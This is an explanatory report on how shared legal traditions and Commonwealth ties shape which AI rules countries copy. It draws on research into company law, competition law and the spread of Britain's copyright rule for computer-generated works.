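# How Shared Legal Traditions Shape Which AI Rules Countries Copy

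## Legal families, the Commonwealth and the copying of laws

A legal family is a group of national legal systems with a common origin and style. Most countries belong wholly or partly to the common law family, which began in England, or the civil law family, which grew out of Roman law on the European continent. European empires carried both across the world, and many former colonies kept taking new laws from the same source after independence. Governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which hardly any older statutes mention, and are again reading one another's texts. It is unclear whether they still tend to copy from countries in their own legal family.

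Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire are neighbours in West Africa with different legal traditions. Ghana, a British colony until 1957, has a common law system and English as its official language. Côte d'Ivoire, a French colony until 1960, has civil law and French. Ghana recently launched an AI strategy, and its main American business group is pressing the government for clearer rules, according to NewsGhana's *AmCham Presses For Clearer AI Rules, Minister Wants Results*. Côte d'Ivoire is preparing a digital strategy to 2035 with AI among its seven pillars, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Côte d'Ivoire Unveils 2035 Digital Strategy With AI Among Seven Priority Pillars*. A national conference in Abidjan chose 77 priority uses for AI in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Impact IA 2026* (2026), and the government promised a roadmap within three weeks.

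If either government turns its plans into law, its drafters will want a model. Ghana's drafters would traditionally look to Britain or other common law countries such as India and Kenya, and Côte d'Ivoire's would look to France. But the main AI law in force in France is the European Union's AI Act, which is also available in English, so the two neighbours could end up with the same text. They could also take a regional approach. *Afrique de l'ouest/Transition Numérique* reports that Djibril Ouattara, the Ivorian minister for digital transition, has called on West African countries to cooperate on AI suited to local needs.

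### Common law, civil law and mixed systems

Scholars have sorted legal systems by language, territory, religion and politics. Dölemeyer explains in *Legal Families* that the two big families differ mainly in their source of law, which is codes in one and court decisions in the other.

In a civil law country, parliament enacts codes that each cover a whole field, such as contracts or crime. A judge deciding a contract dispute starts from the relevant article and works out what it means for the facts. Drafters write general clauses, such as a duty to act in good faith, and leave judges to apply them to situations nobody foresaw. In a common law country, judges also apply statutes, but read them alongside earlier decisions, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. Drafters there prefer long definitions and lists of exceptions. *Good faith, the common law and the CISG* notes, in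 discussing the 1980 UN convention on international sales, that common lawyers are uneasy with abstract statements because they think these put legal certainty at risk.

Common law judges also read each other's decisions across borders. A Ghanaian judge with a novel case can look up how an English or Canadian court dealt with a similar one and adopt its reasoning. Lawyers call such a foreign decision persuasive authority, meaning that the judge may follow it but need not. Civil law judges sometimes look abroad too, but the practice matters more in the common law world because case law matters more there. A rule can spread this way without any parliament voting on it.

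In practice, the contrast is less sharp. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, describes how French judges developed a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without fault) for damage by things in a person's custody. They based it on one article of the French civil code, whose wording hardly supported it. Italy and the Netherlands had codes that were largely translations of the French one, yet neither developed such a system. French judges made law much as English judges do, and the same words led to different law in different countries.

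The term "mixed legal system" usually refers to places such as South Africa, Scotland, Quebec, Louisiana and the Philippines, where English or American law was added to a civil law base. According to Graziadei, these systems often take their private law, such as property law, from the civil law tradition, and their constitutional law, courts and procedure from the Anglo-American one. A South African drafter can therefore draw on both traditions, and which one matters may depend on whether the AI rule concerns liability between citizens or the powers of a regulator.

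The classification has its critics. The legal theorist William Twining taught first-year students in Khartoum in the late 1950s with a map that put almost every country in one of two legal families. He now regards that map as primitive, partly because it exaggerated the divide and neglected hybrids. Dölemeyer adds that a country's family can vary with the branch of law and change over time; the socialist family has almost vanished since 1989. Graziadei makes the more damaging criticism that resemblances within a family mostly result from past copying, so using family to explain copying risks circular reasoning. The useful test is whether countries now free to choose their models still choose from within the family.

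### What the Commonwealth is

The Commonwealth is a voluntary association of 56 countries, most of them former British territories, and is easily confused with the common law family. It has no parliament, and its decisions do not become law in any member country. Its Secretariat in London can publish a model law, a draft statute for countries to adapt and enact, but each member decides whether to use it.

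Commonwealth membership and common law only partly overlap. Mozambique, a former Portuguese colony with civil law, joined in 1995. Rwanda, once under Belgian rule, joined in 2009, and Gabon and Togo, both with French-style law, joined in 2022. South Africa is a member with a mixed system. Cameroon, also a member, inherited French law in most of its territory and English law in the rest. The United States and Ireland have common law but are not members. These mismatches help show whether a rule spread through the Commonwealth or through a shared legal tradition, which is hard to tell from a country like Ghana that is both a member and a common-law country.

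### Do laws survive the move?

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that one country takes from another's law. Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced the metaphor at almost the same time in 1974, according to *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation*, a German study of transplants in law reform.

Watson (1993), in the second edition of *Legal Transplants*, argues that lawyers borrow most of a society's law from elsewhere, so most law operates in a society very different from the one that first produced it. His cases run from the ancient Near East to modern New Zealand. He attributes the borrowing to the legal profession, because lawyers have to argue from authority and an existing foreign rule has authority that a new idea lacks. Lawyers may not choose wisely, and in his account of how Scotland adopted Roman law, chance and mistake played a part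 alongside authority. In *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formats*, Watson (1995) adds that the legal culture of lawyers determines which systems they borrow from. If he is right, a drafter who learned law from English cases will choose English-style text even where a French text would work better.

Pierre Legrand, who teaches at the Sorbonne, denies that legal transplants happen at all. In an essay also available in Portuguese as *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*, he accepts that ideas and forms of words cross borders. But he argues that a rule consists of its words and the meaning a legal culture gives them. Lawyers in the receiving country give the words a new meaning, so the rule becomes a different one. Watson replied that he had long said a rule changes when it is transplanted, and that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses.

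That reply narrows the dispute a good deal, because Graziadei accepts that local users decide what an import means. He objects that Legrand treats each culture as a sealed unit, when cultures have always borrowed from one another. The French liability rule fits this middle position, since the text moved intact but judges in France and abroad applied it differently.

Gunther Teubner rejects the "transplant" metaphor for another reason. It suggests that the receiving system either rejects a foreign rule or absorbs it, whereas he argues that the rule works as an irritant. Lawyers have to rebuild its meaning from scratch, and in doing so they alter the domestic law around it. His example in *Legal Irritants* (1998) is good faith in Britain. English judges had refused to recognise a general duty of good faith between negotiating parties, one of them calling it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial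 position of the parties". Then a European directive obliged Britain to treat a consumer contract term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it tilted the contract heavily against the consumer. Because British and continental businesses also operate in different economic settings, Teubner expected a common European text to produce new differences.

Teubner argues that Legrand cannot easily explain the many legal transfers between Western countries that went quickly and smoothly, and that Watson pays too little attention to the outside pressures that lead lawyers to look for a foreign rule. Comparing AI statutes can test Watson's claim that lawmakers copy readily. Testing what Legrand and Teubner say about the results of copying requires studying how regulators and courts behave some years after enactment, and most AI statutes are too young for that.

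### Why governments copy

Political scientists usually name four mechanisms of diffusion, the process by which one country's adoption of a rule changes the chance that another adopts it.

The first is coercion. Napoleon's government put the French civil code of 1804 into force in territories that France annexed or ruled, and in Poland officials did not translate it. Outside pressure can be milder than conquest. Graziadei counts the legal changes that Central and Eastern European countries made to join the EU as reform under conditions.

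Competition leads governments to copy laws because they fear losing business. In 1899 the US state of Delaware modelled its company statute on neighbouring New Jersey's permissive one to attract firms that were registering there.

Learning happens when a government adopts a rule because it seems to have worked elsewhere. Germany introduced compulsory insurance for workplace accidents in 1884, and other parliaments set up their own schemes over the following decades. Graziadei cites workers' compensation as an example of reforms that followed each other so quickly that they were probably connected.

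A country that imitates another's law, rather than learning from it, gives more weight to the source's standing than to the law's results. When Kemal Atatürk's government wanted to make Turkey a modern secular state, it took its civil code of 1926 from Switzerland, a country with which it had very little in common. Most of the population resisted the change, and unofficial law still operates in Turkey alongside the code.

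A law can spread for several of these reasons. France imposed its code on the Netherlands, but the Dutch code of 1838, enacted long after Napoleon's fall, was still essentially a translation of it. According to Graziadei, this was because much of the content was already familiar and the loose drafting made it easy to adapt. In many places, colonial law was likewise imposed by force and later kept by choice, or at least through inertia. Legal family probably matters most for learning and imitation. Drafters can quickly understand a statute from their own legal family and fit it to their existing courts, and their training has usually taught them whose law deserves respect. Family matters much less when a country copies a law to meet a lender's conditions or because it fears losing investment.

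EU law can spread by all four routes. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and she distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because one set of products and procedures costs less than several, and no foreign parliament has to act. In the de jure form, foreign governments enact similar laws. Companies that already comply may lobby for these laws because they put local rivals under the same burden. Only the de jure form is copying in the legal sense, though the de facto form can lead to it. The EU market attracts common law and civil law countries alike, so a strong Brussels effect would weaken the link between a country's legal family and the laws it copies. The strength of the effect for AI is disputed.

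### Telling copying from coincidence

Similar laws do not prove that one country copied another. Two governments facing the same technology may write similar rules independently, or both may have drawn on a third text. Four kinds of evidence help to establish whether copying took place.

Shared wording is the most direct evidence of copying. English judges have long asked whether a right over a neighbour's land was "continuous and apparent" before letting it pass with a sale. The same phrase appears in articles 688 to 694 of the French civil code, and an 1839 English textbook by Charles Gale carried it over from there. Long identical passages in the same order are much stronger evidence than short stock phrases, which prove little by themselves. Because translation hides shared wording, a search for matching text will find more copying between countries that share a language, and these often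 belong to the same legal family.

Shared mistakes and odd features avoid part of this problem because they survive translation. Two drafters may independently arrive at the same sensible rule, but they are unlikely to invent the same faulty cross-reference or to give duties to a type of agency that exists in only one of the two countries.

Drafting records and citations, such as committee reports and explanatory notes that name a foreign law, show which sources the drafters consulted, but they also need careful reading. Graziadei notes that reformers sometimes disguise a foreign import as local custom, and elsewhere present a local idea as foreign to win acceptance. Credit can also go to the wrong source. The Torrens system of land registration is named after Robert Torrens, who promoted it in South Australia, but a German immigrant, Ulrich Hübbe, had drafted the project on the model of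 the Hanseatic cities. French colonial authorities later introduced versions of it in Tunisia, Morocco and Madagascar, although land registration in most of France worked quite differently, so this rule also crossed between legal families.

The last kind of evidence is where the drafters trained and who paid them. Reitz recalls in *Remembering Alan Watson* that Watson, the theorist of legal transplants, helped to revise Armenia's draft civil code at the request of the US government's aid agency. Between 1990 and the mid-2000s, the World Bank supported 330 rule-of-law projects at a cost of almost $3 billion. A foreign adviser's involvement shows that copying would have been easy, not that it happened.

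Even good evidence of copying may leave the route unclear. Twining warns against assuming that country A simply imports a statute from country B on a given date. Much of China's draft civil code of 1911 was German in content, but its drafters worked from the Japanese code. Similarly, EU wording in an African AI bill may have come directly from the EU, from a neighbour's bill or from a consultant's template.

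### Rival explanations

Suppose Ghana does copy a British text. Legal family would explain it, and so would several other things that Ghana and Britain share.

Language is the most obvious factor that overlaps with legal tradition. Drafters copy what they can read, and some of the earliest attempts to define legal families started from language, so the two overlap almost by definition. Colonial history is a separate explanation for copying, since it left behind ministries, universities and personal ties as well as law. Graziadei observes that law students from French-speaking Africa often still approach the law through the provisions of the French code. Trade and aid also tend to follow colonial ties, and a donor can pay for a draft whatever the recipient country's legal tradition. Research on company law, chiefly by Holger Spamann, finds copying within families well after independence, but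 that alone cannot separate the effect of tradition from those of language, colonial history, trade and aid.

International bodies offer countries another source of AI rules, one that doesn't depend on legal family. Angola has civil law from Portugal, while neighbouring Namibia has a mixed system and belongs to the Commonwealth. In June 2026 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, presented an assessment of Angola's readiness for AI. allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026) reports that the country was prepared on 50.9% of the indicators and partly prepared on another 32.7%. UNESCO's method includes policy recommendations in line with its own text on AI ethics. *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (Shiimi, 2026) reports that Namibia's Cabinet has ordered an internal policy on how civil servants use AI. If Namibian officials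 also drew on UNESCO's text, the two countries' rules could become similar despite their different legal traditions.

The most informative cases are those where legal family, language and Commonwealth membership would predict copying from different places. Rwanda has a civil law inheritance but now uses English in government and belongs to the Commonwealth. Quebec legislates in French and has a civil code, but is part of a mostly common law federation. Mozambique shares Portuguese and a civil law background with Brazil, and Commonwealth membership with all but one of its neighbours.

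## What research on company and competition law found

Much of modern company law was written after the European empires ended. A former colony that adopted British or French shareholder rules in 1980 was free to choose others, so its choice is evidence of whether legal families still guide copying. Competition law, which bans cartels and abuses of market power, is even newer in most countries. Researchers have found that the two kinds of law spread in different patterns.

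### The legal origins debate

In 1997 and 1998 the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published comparisons of how well the law protects investors in 49 countries. They grouped the countries by "legal origin" (English, French, German or Scandinavian), their term for legal family, and scored the rights each country's law gave investors. Common law countries scored highest and French civil law countries lowest, and countries with stronger protection tended to have larger stock markets. Other researchers then applied the method to labour law, courts and military conscription.

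Bradford, Chang and colleagues (2020) recount in *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* that the link between common law and investor protection disappeared once Holger Spamann, then at Harvard Law School, corrected coding mistakes in the early scores. Later work by some of the same economists uses better data and still shows gaps. Spamann (2009), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, cites an index of how far the law stops company insiders from enriching themselves in deals with their own firm. England scores 0.95 on it, Singapore 1 and France 0.38.

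Cioffi and Smith (2009), in *Legal Regimes and Political Particularism*, doubt that law causes the economic differences between legal families at all. The theory covers many countries where courts and officials barely enforce the law. If economic results differ by legal family even there, something other than law must be the cause. They suspect politics, because a country's legal family may simply indicate the kind of state that its colonial rulers set up. They add that some countries have moved between stock-market and bank finance, although a country's legal origin cannot change.

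Cabrelli and Siems (2015), in *Convergence, Legal Origins, and Transplants in Comparative Corporate Law*, had lawyers in ten countries solve the same ten hypothetical company law disputes and compared the answers. They found some signs of legal transplants but concluded that legal origins explain little in today's company law. However, eight of the countries are European, and the others are the United States and Japan. Spamann accepts that rich countries often borrow across legal families, but his claim is about former colonies, where the answer could be different.

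### Where former colonies get their company law

Spamann explains the pattern economists found by continued copying within legal families. Research on these families distinguishes core countries, such as England and France, from the periphery countries that copy their law. If Ghana keeps copying England and Senegal keeps copying France, their laws will differ because English and French law do, whether or not there is a deep difference between common law and civil law.

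To find out whether such copying outlasted colonial rule, he examined 32 countries in the periphery and the richer "semi-periphery", such as Ireland. Nine had common law: Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, India, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Kenya and Nigeria. Seven had French-style civil law: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Venezuela, Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. The other sixteen were the African members of OHADA, which writes uniform business law for mostly French-speaking states.

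In each place he checked which countries' cases and books the main company law treatises cited and, where he could, where their authors had studied. Treatises matter because practising lawyers rely on them, and because their authors, or colleagues with the same training, draft the statutes and decide the cases. The leading American, French and German treatises that he checked for comparison cited no foreign law. He also read reports and other accounts of how statutes came about, looking for foreign drafters, foreign models and copied text.

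One study found no use of any source from outside the common law world in its nine common law jurisdictions. The preface to one Indian treatise promised a discussion of Japanese, German and French law, but the study found no reference to them in the main text. Kenya's Companies Act of 1962 was largely a verbatim copy of Britain's 1948 Act. Singapore's 1967 Act was identical to Malaysia's 1965 Act, which followed one from the Australian state of Victoria, which in turn followed the British Act. When Singapore copied its securities law from Australia, the drafters left in a cross-reference with the Australian paragraph number.

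The wording of one clause shows roughly when each country copied it from Britain. In 1948 Britain gave minority shareholders a remedy against "oppressive" conduct, and in 1962 an official committee proposed extending it to "unfairly prejudicial" conduct. India, Ireland and Kenya, which copied early, had only the older term when Spamann surveyed them in 2006, while Malaysia, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had the newer one. Hong Kong adopted the committee's proposal in 1978, two years before Britain did.

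Some countries moved away from British law, but usually to another common law source. New Zealand's 1993 Act drew on Ontario law and an American model statute. Before replacing its copy of the British Act in 1990, Nigeria studied company law in Britain, Canada, India, Ghana and the Caribbean. Its law reform commission explained that English works interpreting the old text were becoming hard to obtain in Nigeria. In Singapore, by contrast, a government committee recommended in 2002 that the country adopt Britain's forthcoming company law almost whole, minus the EU influences. The only alternative it considered was Delaware law, which it rejected partly because Singapore lacked American enforcement tools such as class actions.

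French-speaking Africa drew on French law just as clearly. OHADA's uniform company law of 1997 closely followed the French statute, and Algeria's 1975 commercial code was a simplified version of the French code of the time. Moroccan treatises on company law, even those written in Arabic, cited mostly French sources and no other Western ones.

Latin American lawyers drew on the laws of more countries. When the drafters of Argentina's 1972 company law met in 1968, they discussed mainly German and Italian law, along with French, Spanish, Brazilian, Mexican and Uruguayan texts, and mentioned British or American law only once or twice. By the end of the century, company laws in Brazil, Chile and Colombia had some American features. Spamann suspects that the shift came late because governments entrust drafting to senior lawyers, who had studied in Europe or with a focus on European law, while younger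 lawyers were going to the United States to study. Latin American countries also copy one another's statutes.

He only summarized East Asia and the formerly socialist countries, which were outside his sample. Both regions drew on a mixture of sources, and the choice was sometimes a matter of chance. For example, Japan rewrote its company law under American occupation and modeled it on an Illinois statute because the American officials in charge happened to be Illinois lawyers.

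Spamann also looked for ways foreign texts might reach drafters. Britain's main institute for legal aid abroad had helped 27 countries in the previous five years, 20 of which had common law. France's national school for judges trained about 3,000 foreign judges a year, nearly all from civil law countries. American agencies worked across legal families, though outside the formerly socialist countries they seem to have spent more effort on the rule of law than on business law. Countries of the same family also trade and invest more with each other. From 2001 to 2005, countries sent more than twice as many students to a host country in their own family as to one outside it. The student figures cover all subjects because none exist for law students alone.

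These findings concern what Spamann calls formal diffusion, the movement of texts, citations and people. He thinks the content of the law spreads with them, because drafters who need a foreign model rarely understand it well enough to remove everything foreign. His example is seats for workers on company boards, which German law requires and English law does not. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia adopted such seats even while moving away from communism, whereas India did not, despite its long socialist aspirations.

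The example is suggestive, but countries in one family may also adopt similar rules without copying because they share some internal feature, such as the way their courts work. Statisticians know this as Galton's problem. Comparing dates of adoption doesn't solve it. In the early 1990s, almost all the countries passing insider trading laws did so at about the same time, whatever their legal family, so any effect of family could show only in the design of the laws. The same problem arises with AI legislation.

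### Predictions for AI law

Spamann did not write about AI, but his findings lead to predictions if AI law spreads as company law did.

- Common law countries in the Commonwealth will take AI rules from one another, from Britain or from North America, and their drafting papers will hardly cite continental European law. A Kenyan, Nigerian or Indian bill modelled directly on the EU AI Act would count against this.
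- French-speaking African countries will work from French texts and with French advisers, perhaps through a regional body like OHADA. An EU-style law there would prove little, because the EU AI Act is also the law in France.
- Latin American countries will combine European and American sources and borrow from their neighbours.
- East Asian and post-Soviet countries will have no fixed source. The nationality of their advisers and the pull of their main trading partners will matter more than legal family.
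- In every region, the people who draft an AI law will tend to have studied in the country whose text they use, or to have taken advice from it.

His sample contains no mixed legal systems, so it provides no basis for predictions about South Africa or the Philippines. He also expected the whole pattern to weaken, because faster communication and closer economic ties might produce standard global models in the twenty-first century. Competition law suggests that this was already happening when he wrote.

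### Competition law took another path

The number of countries with competition laws has grown from fewer than 30 in the 1980s to more than 130 today, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", has worked on two large studies of these laws.

In the 2020 study, Bradford and colleagues tested whether countries with the same legal origin have more similar laws. They used one database that codes 170 yes-or-no features of property law, such as whether someone can become the owner of land by occupying it long enough, and another that codes 91 features of competition law. Ninety-one countries appear in both, which makes 4,095 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how closely the laws matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite on every feature) to 1 (identical). Albania and Vietnam, for instance, agree on 121 of the 170 property features, which gives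 a score of 0.45.

| | Property law | Competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, different legal origins | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Average similarity, same legal origin | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Effect of shared origin after controls | +0.09 | +0.01 |

The controls account for each country's general tendency to resemble others, the distance between countries and shared borders. The property effect would move a pair of countries from the middle of the ranking to about the top quarter. The competition effect is negligible.

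Of the 1,816 country pairs with a shared legal origin in this comparison, 1,596 are French and only 78 are common law, because just 13 of the 91 countries have common law. But the pattern held when Bradford and colleagues looked at each family separately, and some Commonwealth countries illustrate it. The competition laws of India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Singapore resemble Taiwan's more than Britain's, although Taiwan belongs to the German branch of civil law. But the four countries' property laws are still similar to those of other common law countries.

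Bradford and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot say which is right. Most countries adopted competition law after 1990, when the EU already had a detailed text to copy, and competition law often governs business across borders. A country can also change its competition law without disturbing much else, whereas property law is tied to many other parts of the legal system. General AI statutes look more like competition law because they are new and cover products that companies sell worldwide. AI rules that amend an old field, such as copyright or accident liability, look more like property law, and legal family could matter more for them.

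In *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019) compared the influence of the EU and American models by coding 36 provisions in the competition laws of 126 countries up to 2010. The United States passed its first competition law in 1890, nearly seventy years before the EU's founding treaty included one. Yet by 2010, 71 countries outside the EU had laws closer to the EU's, and 22 had laws closer to the American ones. About 51% of countries outside the EU also used at least one of six characteristic EU phrases and none of three American ones, while 10% did the reverse. That count favors the EU because the search covered twice as many EU phrases, but the most common EU phrase still appeared in 48 countries, compared with 25 for the most common American phrase.

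Legal family still had some influence. The laws of Australia, Canada and New Zealand stayed closer to US law in both content and wording, but India used phrases from EU law, and a 2001 report to its parliament described the competition bill as "closely in tune with" the European rules.

Countries can also adopt EU rules indirectly when they copy from a country in their own legal family. Hong Kong and Singapore copied much of their competition law from Britain, which had by then incorporated EU rules into its own. Singapore therefore imported EU competition rules, although its committee had wanted British company law without the EU influences. Ecuador likewise copied its competition law almost word for word from Spain.

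Bradford and colleagues attribute the EU's lead partly to pressure. Of 88 trade agreements the EU had signed with outside countries, 64 required the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no such law before it negotiated its 1995 customs union with the EU, and then passed one modeled on the EU's. They also credit the appeal of the EU rules, which are detailed enough to help officials with little experience and are available in Spanish, Portuguese and French. The EU has also been more willing than the United States to let competition law serve aims besides economic efficiency, such as protecting small firms, which made EU-style laws easier to pass in countries where many people distrusted free markets.

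If AI law spreads as competition law did, both common law and civil law countries should copy from the EU AI Act, especially where trade with the EU matters or regulators want precise instructions. The common law members of the Commonwealth are the best place to test this, because they should borrow a lot from the EU if AI law follows the pattern of competition law, but little if it follows that of company law.

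### Legal family or colonial history?

Even where countries do copy laws from others in their legal family, the shared legal tradition may not be the cause. Most countries did not choose their legal family, so the pattern does not arise simply because rich or market-minded countries picked common law. But colonial powers brought their language, schools and trade links along with their law, which makes the effects hard to separate.

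Daniel Klerman, Paul Mahoney, Spamann and Mark Weinstein tried to separate the effects of law from those of empire in a 2011 article. According to the 2020 study by Bradford and colleagues, Klerman and his co-authors noted that British colonies were already richer than French ones at the time of colonisation, so their greater wealth today need not come from common law. They also built a dataset that records legal origin and colonial ruler separately. The two usually coincide, but Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands also spread French-style law to their colonies, and some British colonies, such as South Africa, have law from more than one tradition. Any attempt to separate the two effects depends mostly on these countries, and there are few of them.

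Bradford and colleagues reran their comparison with the new dataset and with a third measure, whether one country had ruled the other or both had the same colonial ruler. Property laws were still more alike among countries with a shared past, but competition laws mostly were not. The estimates overlapped so much that the researchers could not tell whether legal origin or colonial history was the better predictor.

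Spamann's student figures give a rough idea of how much legal family matters apart from colonial ties. After he controlled for each host country's general popularity, a shared legal family was associated with 3.3 times as many students. When he also controlled for colonial ties, the figure fell to about 1.4, while students from former colonies were some 25 times as likely to study in the former ruler's universities as elsewhere. For AI law, better evidence of the influence of legal tradition rather than colonial ties would be a British-style bill in a common law country that Britain never ruled, or a French-style one in a former Belgian colony.

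### The transplant effect

A copied law may also fail to work. In 2003 Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard found that countries tended to have ineffective legal systems if they had imported their law without adapting it and their people were unfamiliar with its basic principles. They called this the transplant effect. People seldom use a law they don't understand, so judges and officials get little practice in applying it. Pistor and other colleagues found that countries with imported company law amended it less often than the countries it came from.

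Spamann collects examples of advisers who ignored local conditions. French consultants put notaries into the company law of Laos, which had no notaries at the time. American lawyers proposed US-style securities regulation to Mongolia before it had a stock exchange. In Russia, a company law that American scholars helped design failed to protect minority shareholders because nobody enforced it properly.

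A shared legal family could reduce the problem, since judges and lawyers already know the style and main concepts of a text from their own tradition. That familiarity may count for less with AI, because duties such as testing a model for bias are new to lawyers in every tradition. Adaptation is easier to check than familiarity, because a drafter who has adapted a foreign AI law will have given its duties to an existing agency and dropped tasks that need testing laboratories the country doesn't have.

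The transplant effect conflicts with one explanation for the spread of EU competition law. Bradford and colleagues argue that precise rules suit poorer countries because officials can apply them without much expertise. But precise rules are also the easiest to copy unchanged, and Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard found that laws imported without adaptation work badly. The competition law data cannot settle the matter because they cover the text of statutes but not their enforcement, which can differ widely even when the text is similar. Russia took much of its competition law from the EU, but cases against companies for charging excessive prices are common there and very rare in the EU.

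## The British copyright rule on computer-made works

Research on property and company law suggests that new rules in old branches of law tend to spread within a legal family. Copyright is an old branch, so a British rule on works made by computers is a small test of this pattern. Parliament passed the rule in 1988, decades before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), and within twelve years five other legal systems had the same rule or one close to it.

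The rule is section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Copyright normally goes first to the author, the person who creates the work. For a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, section 9(3) treats the author as the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are ...". A separate definition, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes in *EU v UK tests*, limits "computer-generated" to works with no human author.

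The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the view that the author of a work made by prompting a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who wrote the prompt. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from creation, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary work. It carries no moral rights, such as the right to be credited.

### Why Parliament added it

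The government had earlier decided against such a rule. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, traces the question through an expert committee's report in 1977, a consultation paper in 1981 and a policy paper in 1986. In the 1986 paper, the government named three possible authors: the programmer, the person who supplied the data and the person running the computer. It concluded that the law needed no special provision, because courts could ask who had contributed the essential skill and labour, as they did for any other work. If nobody had, there was nothing for copyright to protect.

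Two years later the special provision was in the Act. Lord Young, the trade secretary, told Parliament that no other copyright law had tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and that the aim was to let people invest in the technology with confidence. The UK government says ministers were also thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems. These were expensive to produce in the 1980s, and it was unclear whether copyright covered them.

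The drafters had existing wording to draw on. Since 1956, British law had defined the maker of a film as the person who undertook the "arrangements necessary" for making it, and the 1988 Act used those words for films and sound recordings just above section 9(3). In effect, the drafters treated the owner of a computer-made text like a film producer, who organises the work and pays for it.

### The copies

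| Place | Statute | Author of a computer-generated work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1988 Act, section 9(3) | Whoever undertakes the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" |
| South Africa | 1978 Act, as amended in 1992 | British formula, extended to computer programs |
| New Zealand | 1994 Act, section 5(2)(a) | British formula |
| India | 1957 Act, as amended in 1994, section 2(d)(vi) | "the person who causes the work to be created" |
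| Hong Kong | 1997 Ordinance, section 11(3) | British formula |
| Ireland | 2000 Act, section 21(f) | British formula |

Shared wording is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence of copying in this case, and it extends beyond the clause on computer-made works. The paragraph on films and sound recordings in NZLII's *Copyright Act 1994* (1994) matches the British Act of 1988 word for word. Britain replaced that paragraph in 1996, but New Zealand kept it, just as several countries kept Britain's old remedy for "oppressed" shareholders after Britain had dropped it.

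Irish copyright law, as published in the Irish Statute Book, lists a film's producer and principal director as its authors, as British law has since 1996. This is weak evidence of copying, because EU law required both countries to recognise the director. The Irish paragraph on relayed broadcasts is better evidence, because it repeats the British one almost exactly, apart from the added words "without alteration". The paragraphs on cable programmes and published editions also follow in the same order as in the British law.

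It is less clear how closely India copied the British rule. Its clause covers the same four kinds of work and uses the term "computer-generated", but it describes the author in different words and does not define the term. Its drafters may have paraphrased the British rule or taken only the idea.

The five other laws share a flaw with the British clause, which is further evidence that they copied it. The clause covers works without a human author, but it applies only to kinds of work that must be original to have copyright, and courts have understood originality as something a human author contributes. Drafters working independently could have avoided this problem by giving computer output a separate right, as the law already did for recordings, but all five laws put it among original works.

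The evidence from drafting records is much weaker. Goold writes that New Zealand and Ireland copied the British model, but he cites only their statutes, not committee papers or explanatory notes. Britain's 1956 Act had applied in Hong Kong, which needed its own statute before the handover to China on 1 July 1997. The new Ordinance took effect a few days earlier. Because the legislature was still under British rule, Hong Kong's copy is little evidence of free choice.

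The drafters' training does not show whether they deliberately copied the British rule or wrote their own variation. Lawyers in all five places had worked with copyright law of British origin since the early twentieth century, and that background would explain either equally well.

New Zealand, Hong Kong and Ireland passed whole new copyright statutes close to the British one, and may have adopted the clause without much thought. South Africa and India added it to older Acts, which looks more like a deliberate choice of this rule. The clause could spread without Commonwealth ties. South Africa adopted it in 1992, after leaving the Commonwealth in 1961 and before rejoining in 1994, and Ireland had been outside since 1949. But every adopter had once been under British rule and used English as a language of legislation.

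### Common law countries without the clause

Australia and Canada met all those conditions but did not adopt the British rule, partly because of timing. Australia's main copyright statute dates from 1968 and followed the British Act of 1956, which did not mention computers. Canada passed a large reform in June 1988, five months before the British Act of 1988 became law. Unfamiliar wording was not the obstacle, since Australia's Act already used the phrase "arrangements necessary" for films and Canada adopted it for films in the 1990s.

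But Australia and Canada have both amended their copyright laws many times since, so they also had chances to add the clause. An Australian review committee recommended some protection for computer-generated material in 1995, but the government did not legislate. In 2010 a federal appeal court held that Telstra's phone directories had no copyright because a largely automated process had produced them. Canada's government listed a British-style rule as one of three options in a 2021 consultation paper, alongside limiting copyright to human works and creating a new right without an author. It held a second consultation but had not chosen an option by early 2025.

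The UK government counts Singapore among the countries with similar protection for computer-made works. That is hard to reconcile with a 2011 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, which held that a literary work needs a human author. Singapore had based its 1987 statute largely on that of Australia, another common law country, whose statute lacked the British clause.

The United States never had the clause either. Its test case is *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture the computer scientist Stephen Thaler produced with his AI system DABUS. Thaler told the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) that he neither prompted the system nor edited the result. The US Copyright Office refused registration because the picture had no human author. An appeal court agreed in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Common law alone therefore does not produce a rule like section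 9(3). The countries that have such a rule revised their statutes after 1988 and looked to Britain's latest text.

### Authorship in civil law countries

French courts look for the imprint of the author's personality in a work, and the German statute protects only "personal intellectual creations". On this view, authorship depends on how the work was made. A legislature can give someone rights in a picture that no human created, but calling that person its author makes little sense. Civil law countries usually protect investment through separate "related rights", such as those of record producers.

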